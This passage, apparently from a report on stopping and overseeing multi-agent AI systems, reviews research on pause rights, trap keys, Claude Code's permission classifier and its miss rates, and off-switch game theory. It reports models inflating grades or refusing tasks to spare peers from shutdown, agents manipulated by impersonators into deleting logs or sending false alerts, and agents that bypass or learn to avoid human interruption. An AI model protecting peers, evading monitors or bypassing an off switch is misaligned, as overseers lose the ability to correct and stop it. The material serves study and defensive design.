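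Strict authentication can even lock out the owner. Another researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen, took its answer as proof, and rejected every other form of identification. If the story had been true, the thief would have kept control and the owner could not have stopped the agents by talking to them. An owner needs a way to stop agents that works outside those accounts, such as a key kept offline. If the key can only pause an agent, losing it does limited damage.

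### Letting anyone pause, but few kill

The usual compromise is to let anyone pause an agent briefly but only a few people shut it down. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) gives some idea of how disruptive a mistaken pause is. The experiment protected a mock records service by planting a fake key where a real one had previously leaked. Any client that used the fake key lost access for 15 minutes, while other clients kept theirs.

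In one run, a legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the fake one, used it and was locked out. With a different model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and left it alone. Each model was small and was run only once, so the results don't give an error rate. The first run does undermine the assumption behind such traps that only an intruder would touch the bait, so Ghifiardi recommends short, reversible and narrow responses. However, a later version of the system renews the block after a new alert, so an agent that keeps repeating its mistake could stay locked out even if each block is short.

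The stop also prevented no additional thefts, because removing the leaked key had already cut successful thefts from 20 out of 20 to none. The trap, when added, identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions.

Brief pauses add up when many people can order them. If each of the twenty researchers could pause Ash for ten minutes, together they could stop it for three hours and twenty minutes, and one person with twenty accounts could do the same. Limiting each person to one pause would therefore require checking identities, which an open channel was supposed to avoid. The company could instead limit public pauses of the target to, say, three a day. That would cap the lost time at half an hour, but a saboteur could use all three in the morning and leave none for the customer at lunchtime. Named holders should be exempt from the cap, and a fourth public request should go to a person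 who has to answer it.

A public pause must also leave the agent's files unchanged. In Ash's case, the memory wipe did more lasting damage than a halt would have.

### Waiting for a pattern

Another approach is to remove agents based on their record instead of on request. In *To trust or not to trust* (2025), a system automatically removed any agent once the system had flagged more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 queries. It caught every malicious agent and, when there was no attack, removed no healthy ones. *DART* (2026) reports a 150-round simulation in which a reputation system quarantined three malicious agents and no healthy ones. Task success fell to 87.6% during the attack and recovered to 99.8% afterwards.

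These results are encouraging about ordinary mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about sabotage, where an attacker tries to make a healthy agent look guilty. The zero was measured without an attack, so the company can't use it to predict how worker B would fare if someone planted evidence against it. Waiting for a pattern is also slow. Ghifiardi's trap cut agents off the first time they used the fake key, so it could catch an intruder within a minute, but one mistake was also enough to lock out a legitimate agent.

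### Reports, logs and limits

Letting anyone report a problem is safer than letting anyone stop an agent, if somebody acts on the report. Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and Mira promised to refuse in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this in Mira's memory files, so the warning may have had no effect beyond that conversation. People can also flood reporting channels, as the ten large emails showed, or use them to spread lies. In a later test, a researcher again posed as Ash's owner and had Ash email its contacts about an invented emergency involving a named person, and recipients were asking about it within minutes.

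Logging every stop helps deter misuse by employees, who can lose their jobs, but hardly deters a stranger using someone else's name. The target must also be unable to alter or delete the log. The stranger posing as Chris had Ash delete its records of its conversations. Ghifiardi's logs link each entry to the one before, so a changed entry can be detected. But the logs are unsigned, so someone who could replace the whole log could recompute the links and avoid detection.

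Authentication doesn't have to slow down a stop. Ghifiardi's system accepts an alert only if it comes from a known sensor, carries a valid signature, is less than 30 seconds old and hasn't been used before. In testing, it rejected forged and replayed alerts. A genuine alert cut off the attacker in about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. But the company had installed that sensor and given it a key in advance, which it can't do for every customer who might phone.

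The customer's complaint could, however, prompt a program with the right to pause worker A to look for the missing account in last night's backup. If the account was there and worker A has since deleted it, the program pauses worker A and calls an employee. The customer doesn't have to prove who they are, because the company has confirmed the deletion itself. This method works for a deleted record, but it is much harder to use when no simple lookup can confirm the harm and someone or something has to judge whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable.

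## AI overseers: models that decide whether another agent continues

A company that runs thousands of agents can't assign a person to judge whether each one's behaviour is acceptable, so it usually gives that job to another AI model, along with the authority to stop the agents it watches. Whether the model should have this authority depends on how often it is wrong and whether it will shut down another agent when necessary.

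Human reviewers set a low standard for an AI overseer to beat. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so an engineer protecting a real database might do better. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them, which suggests that people examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

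### The veto in Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an action gets through:

1. Claude Code allows actions that only read, actions that the user's own narrow rules permit, and edits to files inside the project.
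2. Anything else, such as a shell command or the start of a subagent, goes to the classifier before it happens.
3. A fast first stage, with instructions to lean towards blocking, answers yes or no.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.
5. Claude receives any refusal along with the reason, and can look for a safer route.

Claude Code passes the decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If a script started the session and there is no user to ask, it ends the process instead.

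The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for its own action, and text planted in a customer record doesn't reach the classifier directly. But this also hides evidence. In the database job, the classifier would receive the employee's request to remove duplicates and worker A's command to merge two records, but not the records themselves, so it couldn't tell that they belonged to two customers with the same name.

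Some of the actions that Anthropic wants the classifier to block are mistaken attempts to stop jobs or processes. In one example, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's. In another case, inside Anthropic, the classifier blocked Claude's attempt to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

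### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic first tested the classifier on its own employees' sessions. The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 sampled actions. They missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

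The classifier did better in the newest figures, from August 2026, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked it with synthetic cases, and after Anthropic's fixes the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gave no new rate of wrong blocks with these results. The latest is still 0.4%, but the stricter classifier may wrongly block more than that.

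Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, got far worse results from tasks they made deliberately ambiguous. The user's goal was clear, but the prompt left open which resources the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. Auto mode missed 81% of the bad actions overall, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were file edits that the classifier never reviewed.

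| Test | Good actions blocked | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees, first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Anthropic's employees, both stages | 0.4% | 17% |
| Commands from the tester study | No figure | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after fixes | No figure | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, reviewed actions only | 31.9% | 70.3% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't treat it as contradicting Anthropic's figures. They also tested an early version, in April 2026. Still, an order like "remove the duplicates" is ambiguous, so the company's error rates could be closer to those Ji and colleagues found than to those for Anthropic's everyday traffic.

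The first two rows show that adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to about a twentieth but more than doubled the misses. Even at a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, an agent taking 200 actions would meet at least one about 55% of the time if wrong blocks were independent. That is tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry after a wrong block. A classifier that ended the whole session at each objection would need a much lower error rate.

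### Grading an agent that a low grade would shut down

An overseer that can end an agent makes a weightier decision than a classifier that refuses one command, and there is evidence that models avoid making it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. In part of the study, each model read a company policy under which a low grade meant shutdown, then graded another agent, its peer, without being asked to protect it.

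*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, describes two grading tasks:

- **Financial report:** the model read a year of the peer's revenue and costs and gave it a grade from A to C. The figures called for a C, which triggered shutdown.
- **Evaluation:** the model scored 20 of the peer's answers. An average below a threshold of 80 or 90 triggered shutdown, and honest scoring put the peer below it.

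The model also read a memory file about 47 rounds of games it had supposedly played with the peer, in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other. The trust score in the file was 9.5 out of 10 when the history was good, 5.2 when it was mixed and 2.1 when it was bad.

Some models are generous or careless graders anyway, so the researchers also ran the tasks without any mention of shutdown. They then subtracted one rate from the other:

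inflation due to the threat = share of inflated grades with the shutdown policy − share without it.

If a model inflated 40% of grades with the policy and 10% without it, the result would be 30 percentage points.

All eight models protected peers in at least some of the tests. They did so even when their shared history with the peer was bad, and more strongly when it was good. Some models also acted against the shutdown in ways unrelated to grading. The paper's headline rate of up to 99% includes those actions, so it isn't a rate of inflated grades.

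The models differed in how open they were. According to Kahn (2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*), Gemini 3 Pro came up with elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Either response leaves a faulty agent running, but an inflated grade looks like a pass, while the company can see a refusal and give the job to someone else.

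### The replication

An independent replication in 2026 repeated the tests on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and history. In most cases, models again favoured their peers, and favoured them more after a good history. The size of the effect replicated less consistently. Results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

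The original researchers then re-ran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up, and the results also differed from their published ones. Google may have changed the model while keeping the same name. If so, a company that tests its overseer only once could later have a different overseer without knowing it.

The replication also included a version in which the peer was a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the employee received about as much protection as the AI agent. In a further test of five sizes of Qwen3.5, the smaller models tended to protect peers more, though not consistently. This is a problem for companies that want a cheap model for routine oversight.

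### Rival explanations and staged scenarios

Nobody has established why the models do this. Kahn lists the explanations the researchers considered: role-playing, patterns copied from training data, an overly broad idea of harm caused by safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. The result with the human employee counts against special loyalty among AI systems. It fits the overly broad idea of harm, but it doesn't rule out role-playing, because a model could also be playing a sympathetic colleague.

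Another possibility is that the prompts caused the behaviour. Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that its prompts did not include such language. But they did tell the model that it couldn't ask for clarification and needed no permission, so it couldn't pass a hard case to a person, as a real overseer could.

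The scenarios also showed the grader a numerical trust score and a policy stating what a low grade would trigger. A company can withhold both, along with records of past cooperation, and have the auditor report only what it finds, such as how many merged records had different birth dates. An ordinary program can then compare that number with a limit and order the stop. The measured inflation is the difference the shutdown policy made, so a grader that never reads the policy should inflate grades less, unless it guesses what the grade is for. This arrangement won't work if the auditor has to order the shutdown itself.

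The choice of model matters too. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a separate experiment in which GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 faced shutdown decisions. Some overrode the decision strategically, some refused on principle and some complied fully. The experiments give a company good reason to test its own auditor on cases where the right answer is a shutdown, and to repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model. They don't measure how often that auditor would spare a faulty agent.

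### One overseer or five

If one overseer is unreliable, the company could appoint several. The result then depends on how many must agree. Suppose there are five whose errors are independent, and each wrongly stops 2% of good jobs and misses 30% of bad ones.

If any one of them may stop a job, a good job survives only if all five leave it alone, so the rate of wrong stops is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A bad job continues only if all five miss it, which happens 0.3⁵ of the time, or 0.24%. For rules that require agreement, the chance that exactly *k* of the five vote to stop is

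C(5, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* overseers from five, and *q* is 0.02 for a good job and 0.7 for a bad one. Adding the chances for three, four and five votes gives the result for a majority.

The last two columns of the table apply these rates to the earlier example of 10 faulty jobs in 10,000. In that example, a correct stop saves 100 units, a needless pause loses 1 and a needless shutdown loses 5.

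| Votes needed | Good jobs stopped | Bad jobs missed | Net benefit of pauses | Net benefit of shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 2% | 30% | 500 | −299 |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.24% | 38 | −3,801 |
| Two of five | 0.38% | 3.1% | 931 | 777 |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 16% | 836 | 833 |
| All five | Almost none | 83% | 168 | 168 |

Letting any one of five overseers stop a job catches nearly every bad job but also stops about 960 good ones, so for shutdowns it is much worse than using a single overseer. Requiring two of the five to agree misses fewer bad jobs and stops fewer good ones than a single overseer does. With these figures, two votes work best for a pause and three for a shutdown, because a needless shutdown does more harm than a needless pause.

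### When the overseers make the same mistakes

The calculation fails if the overseers tend to be wrong about the same jobs. Five copies of one model share the same training, including its gaps, so if they read the same log with the same instructions, they will often reach the same conclusion. A forged record that fools one will probably fool the rest. If all five always agree, every rule in the table has the error rates of a single overseer, 2% and 30%.

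Researchers have measured how far real models are from independence, mostly with models that judge text. They use the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges fail on exactly the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

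Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with that correlation can't raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous even to people, but item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in accuracy.

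Using overseers from different companies adds less protection than their number suggests, because their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied a much larger set of models and found that the more accurate two models are, the more often they give the same wrong answer, even if different companies built them.

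In some tests, judges still correlate more when they share a model or model family. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product labels for online shops, reports a correlation between judges of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. When Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random starting points, the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

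None of these judges had to decide whether to stop an agent, so the numbers are only a guide. A simple way to estimate how much a correlation of 0.4 would matter for the five overseers is to assume that they all make the same decision on 40% of jobs and decide independently on the rest.

| Votes needed | Good jobs stopped: independent | Good jobs stopped: correlated | Bad jobs missed: independent | Bad jobs missed: correlated |
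|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 6.6% | 0.24% | 12% |
| Two of five | 0.38% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 14% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.8% | 16% | 22% |

Each rule's error rates move 40% of the way back to those of a single overseer. When any one overseer can stop a job, the overseers now miss 50 times as many bad jobs as before, and when a majority is required, they wrongly stop about 100 times as many good ones. The net benefit of majority shutdowns falls from 833 units to about 380. Requiring two votes for a pause and three for a shutdown is still best, but other patterns of shared error could change that even at the same correlation.

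Shared errors also make overseers lenient, even without peer-preservation. When a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. If worker A and the auditor run on the same model, and that model tends to treat matching names as proof of a duplicate, the auditor may approve the deletions it should stop. Peer-preservation would add to this leniency, since all eight models in the peer-preservation study erred in the same direction.

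### Overseers that fail separately

A panel can still be worth having. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together they beat every individual judge. Other panels did worse than their best member. On one of Kohli's datasets, nine judges together scored 77.7%, while the best one alone scored 84.2%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. A company that has one strong overseer can therefore get worse decisions by adding weaker ones that share mistakes with each other.

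Combining models of different strength may help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes on their main dataset, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%, so more independence didn't guarantee a better decision. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers before choosing a voting rule.

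Giving the overseers different evidence should also help. One could check worker A's commands against the employee's request, as Claude Code's classifier does, while another compares the merged records with last night's backup. Neither would see a false statement in the log. The second check might not need a language model.

Having a person approve every action adds little to what a classifier catches. In Anthropic's tester study, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

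People can contribute more if they review fewer cases. They should see the cases on which the overseers disagree, along with a random sample of the jobs that every overseer approved, because the overseers can all make the same error. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them.

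## The off-switch game with several agents

An agent with broad access to a company's systems may find a way around an order to stop, even when the overseer is right to give it. Some researchers therefore study when an agent that could bypass its off switch would choose not to. They call an agent corrigible if it lets a human correct it or switch it off.

### One agent and one human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single choice by an agent considering an action, such as launching an advertising campaign. The agent can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch. It can propose the campaign and wait for the human to approve it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. The agent's goal is to get the best result for the human, but it isn't sure how much the campaign is worth to them.

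That uncertainty can make waiting for the human's decision worthwhile. Suppose a campaign is equally likely to earn 10 units or lose 6. Launching it without asking earns an average of 2. If the human always judges correctly, waiting earns an average of 5, because the campaign runs only when it will earn 10. If the human is wrong 20% of the time, waiting earns an average of 3.4. At 40%, the average falls to 1.8, and the agent does better by launching without permission.

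Waiting can help the agent only if the human's decision depends on the campaign's value. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. An agent that is certain of the value has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance of a human mistake is a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes bypass a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

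Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove exactly where the balance tips if the agent's belief about the value follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The agent waits if

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² ÷ (2*β*).

Here *μ* is the value the agent expects, and the bars denote its absolute value. The standard deviation *σ* measures how unsure the agent is, and *β* measures how error-prone the human is. The human approves a campaign of value *u* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*u*/*β*)). When *β* is near 0, the human is almost never wrong, but as *β* grows very large, the human approves any campaign about half the time, whatever its value. At *β* = 1, the human approves a campaign worth 1 unit 73% of the time and one that loses 1 unit 27% of the time.

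When *σ* and *β* are both 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 waits, one that expects 0.6 launches without asking, and one that expects −0.6 switches itself off without asking. Doubling *σ* raises the threshold to 2, and doubling *β* lowers it to 0.25.

A designer can't simply maximize *σ*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent less sure than its evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their result also assumes that the human is the agent's only source of information about the value. Otherwise the agent might disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. In a company with several agents, an agent could get that information from the others' logs and messages.

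Today's language models may not reason like the agent in the game. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which examines agents that treat their goal as settled, accepts that uncertainty about the goal can give an agent a reason to keep its off switch. But it also describes a more direct way to get this behaviour, which is to reward deference in training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. A model trained that way might wait when it should launch according to the formula, or the training might fail in unfamiliar situations.

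### Two campaigns and one manager

Agrawal and colleagues add a second agent. A firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent, and a single marketing manager has an off switch for both agents. If both campaigns run, the firm gives 40% of the budget to campaign 1 and 60% to campaign 2. With *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the value of each campaign run alone, the value of running both is

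0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂.

Both agents always receive the same payoff as the firm, so neither is selfish. They differ only in their estimates. Each expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. Every estimate has *σ* = 1, and the manager has *β* = 1. The agents know each other's estimates, but they choose at the same time and can't communicate.

The first number in each cell of the table is agent 1's expected value, and the second is agent 2's.

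| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. Agent 2 does the same if agent 1 is off. Each agent alone would therefore defer to the manager, as expected from the threshold of 0.5.

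If both agents plan to wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 but could get 0.41 by launching. If it launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching too and only 0.03 from waiting. And if agent 2 launches, agent 1 expects to lose 0.10 by launching and 0.18 by waiting. So when both launch, neither can gain by changing only its own choice. This is called a Nash equilibrium, and there is no other unless the agents choose at random. The manager therefore doesn't get to decide on either campaign, despite having an off switch for each agent.

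Each agent bypasses the manager because, if it waited, the manager could run only the campaign the other agent favours. Agent 1 expects that campaign to lose money, and an error-prone manager might choose it. By launching, agent 1 guarantees at least 40% of the budget for the campaign it favours, and agent 2 has the same reason to secure its 60%. Yet both agents expect a worse result than if both had waited. Agent 1 expects −0.10 instead of 0.39, and agent 2 expects 0.10 instead of 0.40.

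Agrawal and colleagues call a group of agents corrigible if it is an equilibrium for all of them to wait and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. The two advertising agents fail this test together, even though each passes it alone.

The example depends on the agents continuing to disagree. Two agents that share a goal and know that their estimates conflict have a reason to revise them. If both adopted the midpoint of their estimates, they would expect zero from each campaign, and neither would have a reason to answer the other's launch with its own. Agrawal and colleagues keep the beliefs fixed and leave learning to later work.

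### When deference carries over to the group

If the value of running both campaigns is *u*₁ + *u*₂, the problem disappears. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group of any size is then corrigible exactly when each member would be corrigible alone. Whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to the value of each of agent 1's options, so it can't change which one is best.

When values don't simply add, what counts is an agent's marginal contribution, the difference its action makes when the other agent also acts. For agent 1 this is

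*z* = *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) − *u*₂,

where *f* gives the value of running both. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 waits only if *z* passes the test that a lone agent's action would have to pass.

Suppose the two campaigns reinforce each other, so that running both earns a bonus of 0.15. Agent 1 expects 0.4 from its own campaign and would wait if it were alone. But if agent 2 launches, agent 1's contribution rises to 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which is above 0.5, so agent 1 launches without asking. An agent can also stop deferring when the campaigns interfere with each other. If it expects −0.4 and faces a penalty of 0.15, its contribution falls to −0.55, and it switches itself off before the manager can decide.

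In the 40/60 example, agent 1's contribution is 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂. Agent 1 expects this to be worth 0.384, and the variance is only 0.32, so the threshold falls to 0.16. Agent 2's expected contribution is 0.576, and its threshold is 0.36. Both expected values are well above their thresholds, so the failure doesn't depend on 0.48 being close to 0.5. By the same formula, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each expects more than 0.3 from its own campaign and an equal loss from the other's. At the lower end of that range, both waiting can also be an equilibrium.

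A more accurate manager, meaning a lower *β*, would make the agents more willing to wait. If *β* were below about 0.6, agent 2 would wait even if agent 1 launched, and below about 0.4, agent 1 would wait even if agent 2 launched. At 0.4, the manager would approve a campaign worth 1 unit 92% of the time, compared with 73% in the example. An overseer's mistakes can therefore both cause wrong stops and give agents a reason to avoid oversight.

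Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even a slight departure from it can break deference. They also report that deference fails under several other ways of combining values. But a slight departure affects few agents. With the bonus of 0.15, only agents that expect between 0.35 and 0.5 switch from waiting to launching.

A company can use this when it divides up work. If worker B corrects addresses only in records that worker A isn't merging, the total value of their work is close to the sum of what each contributes. If both edit the same records, a corrected address can change which records look like duplicates, and their contributions no longer simply add up.

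### What the game implies for stop rights

The manager has the right to stop every agent and still loses control, so a company can't confirm that it controls a group of agents by checking that each one has an off switch. But launching a campaign in this game means overriding the switch, and a company can sometimes make that impossible, for instance by letting only the manager's account submit campaigns to the advertising platform.

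Agrawal and colleagues don't analyse a firm that can block only one agent, but we can work out the outcomes from their table. If the firm blocks agent 1 from launching by itself, agent 2 expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from launching, so both wait. If the firm blocks only agent 2, agent 1 still launches, because it expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting.

The order of moves also matters. If agent 1 has to choose first and agent 2 sees the choice, agent 1 waits, because launching would lead agent 2 to launch as well. If agent 2 chooses first, both launch. In this example, constraining the right agent can be enough to make both defer. The margin of 0.01 is far too small to support a general rule about which agent to constrain.

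Letting the agents talk wouldn't be enough in the advertising game, because agent 1 would gain by breaking a promise to wait. An earlier version of the paper has an example in which talking might help. There, Agrawal and colleagues imagine that two nations' AI systems detect a threat to the undersea cable network:

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
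| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

The systems are in equilibrium if both wait or if both act, so this pair isn't corrigible as a group either. A system does better by acting only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act, so reassurance could keep both waiting and a false alarm could make both act. The payoffs are invented. The example also has two human holders, where the advertising game has one, because each system answers to its own government.

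No agent in these examples can stop another. If agent 1 had the right to stop agent 2, it would do so, because its best result in the table is the 0.49 it expects when agent 2 is off and agent 1 waits. Agent 1 would then defer to the manager about its own campaign, but only after removing the other campaign from the manager's choice. This result follows from the pessimism built into the example, so it isn't a general argument against letting agents stop each other. The game also leaves out any reluctance to stop another agent, such as *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found. A company therefore can't use the game to decide which agent should hold a switch.

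### Giving the decision to whoever knows more

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering who should decide. Here, the human and the agent may each know something the other doesn't. In one example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth zero.

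| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the human does best by approving only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The human does better if the agent runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Old code does little harm on the wrong version, and the human can infer from being asked that the code is new.

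An agent can thus have a good reason to bypass even a human who never makes a mistake. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything useful that the other knows, it can decide alone without loss. When each party knows something useful that the other doesn't, giving the human more information or letting the agent send more messages can, in some games, make the agent wait less often under the best plan. The best achievable result never gets worse, however, so less deference doesn't always mean a worse outcome.

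For the database job, this suggests that the right to stop worker A should go to someone who can see both the customer records and the employee's request. Worker A knows most about the merges, but that doesn't justify letting it decide for itself whether to stop, because the proof assumes that the human and the agent want the same thing. That may be false if worker A is faulty or someone has deceived it.

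An overseer can sometimes be useful while knowing much less than the agent. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), one agent and one human learn over many rounds. The agent chooses to act or ask, and the human chooses to trust or oversee it. Oversight takes effect only if the agent has asked. Overman and Bayati tested this on a simulated grid with patches of lava. The human didn't know the agent's goal and could only pick at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent still learned to ask near the lava, and the pair completed the task without entering it.

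In a second test, two language models played the agent and the human on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, and the method reduced safety violations. Overman and Bayati also prove that an agent that gains by acting more independently can't make the human worse off. This guarantee holds only if the designer sets both sides' rewards in a particular way, and it covers a single agent, so it doesn't apply to two that might pre-empt each other.

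*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to secure deference without relying on uncertainty. It gives the agent a small set of separate goals and, among other things, checks whether its off switch still works. Agents that create other agents must also make them corrigible, which would matter if the planner started a new worker. Whether a group of such agents would stay corrigible is a separate question. Agrawal and colleagues found their failure in agents that defer because they are uncertain, so it may not apply to these agents.

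### Agents whose interests may conflict

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies games with two agents, each of which can take one of two ordinary actions or ask a human. It starts with games in which each agent's best action is the same whatever the other does. For some combinations of beliefs, both agents ask the human, and they are more inclined to ask if the human is more reliable.

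In the next example, the agents are unsure whether they are playing a game more like rock-paper-scissors, in which each agent's best action depends on the other's. Both still ask the human under some beliefs, but under others an agent becomes less likely to ask as the human becomes more reliable. A company therefore can't assume that a more reliable overseer always makes its agents more willing to defer, although one would in the advertising example.

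Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. Such an agent needs oversight because it might disrupt critical systems to expel the intruder. It can ask a human who has seen the attacker's move. If the defender believes this human is fully rational and on its side, some uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make it ask. If it believes the human chooses by tossing a coin, asking is never better than acting alone. If it believes the human will always pick the worse option, it never asks.

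That last result is useful if an intruder has taken over the human's account. But a defender that wrongly concluded this had happened would ignore its real overseer, so an attacker could try to discredit the human instead of impersonating them.

### Agents that learn from each other's interruptions

Agents that keep learning can also learn from being stopped. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Both cars learn by trial and error, with rewards for going fast and small penalties for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never brakes when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that tailgating prevents the braking. As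 a result, Adam is afraid to brake when there is snow on the road, even though his brake still works.

Similarly, if the auditor in the database job never pauses worker A during an update shared with worker B, worker B could learn to keep a shared update open all the time.

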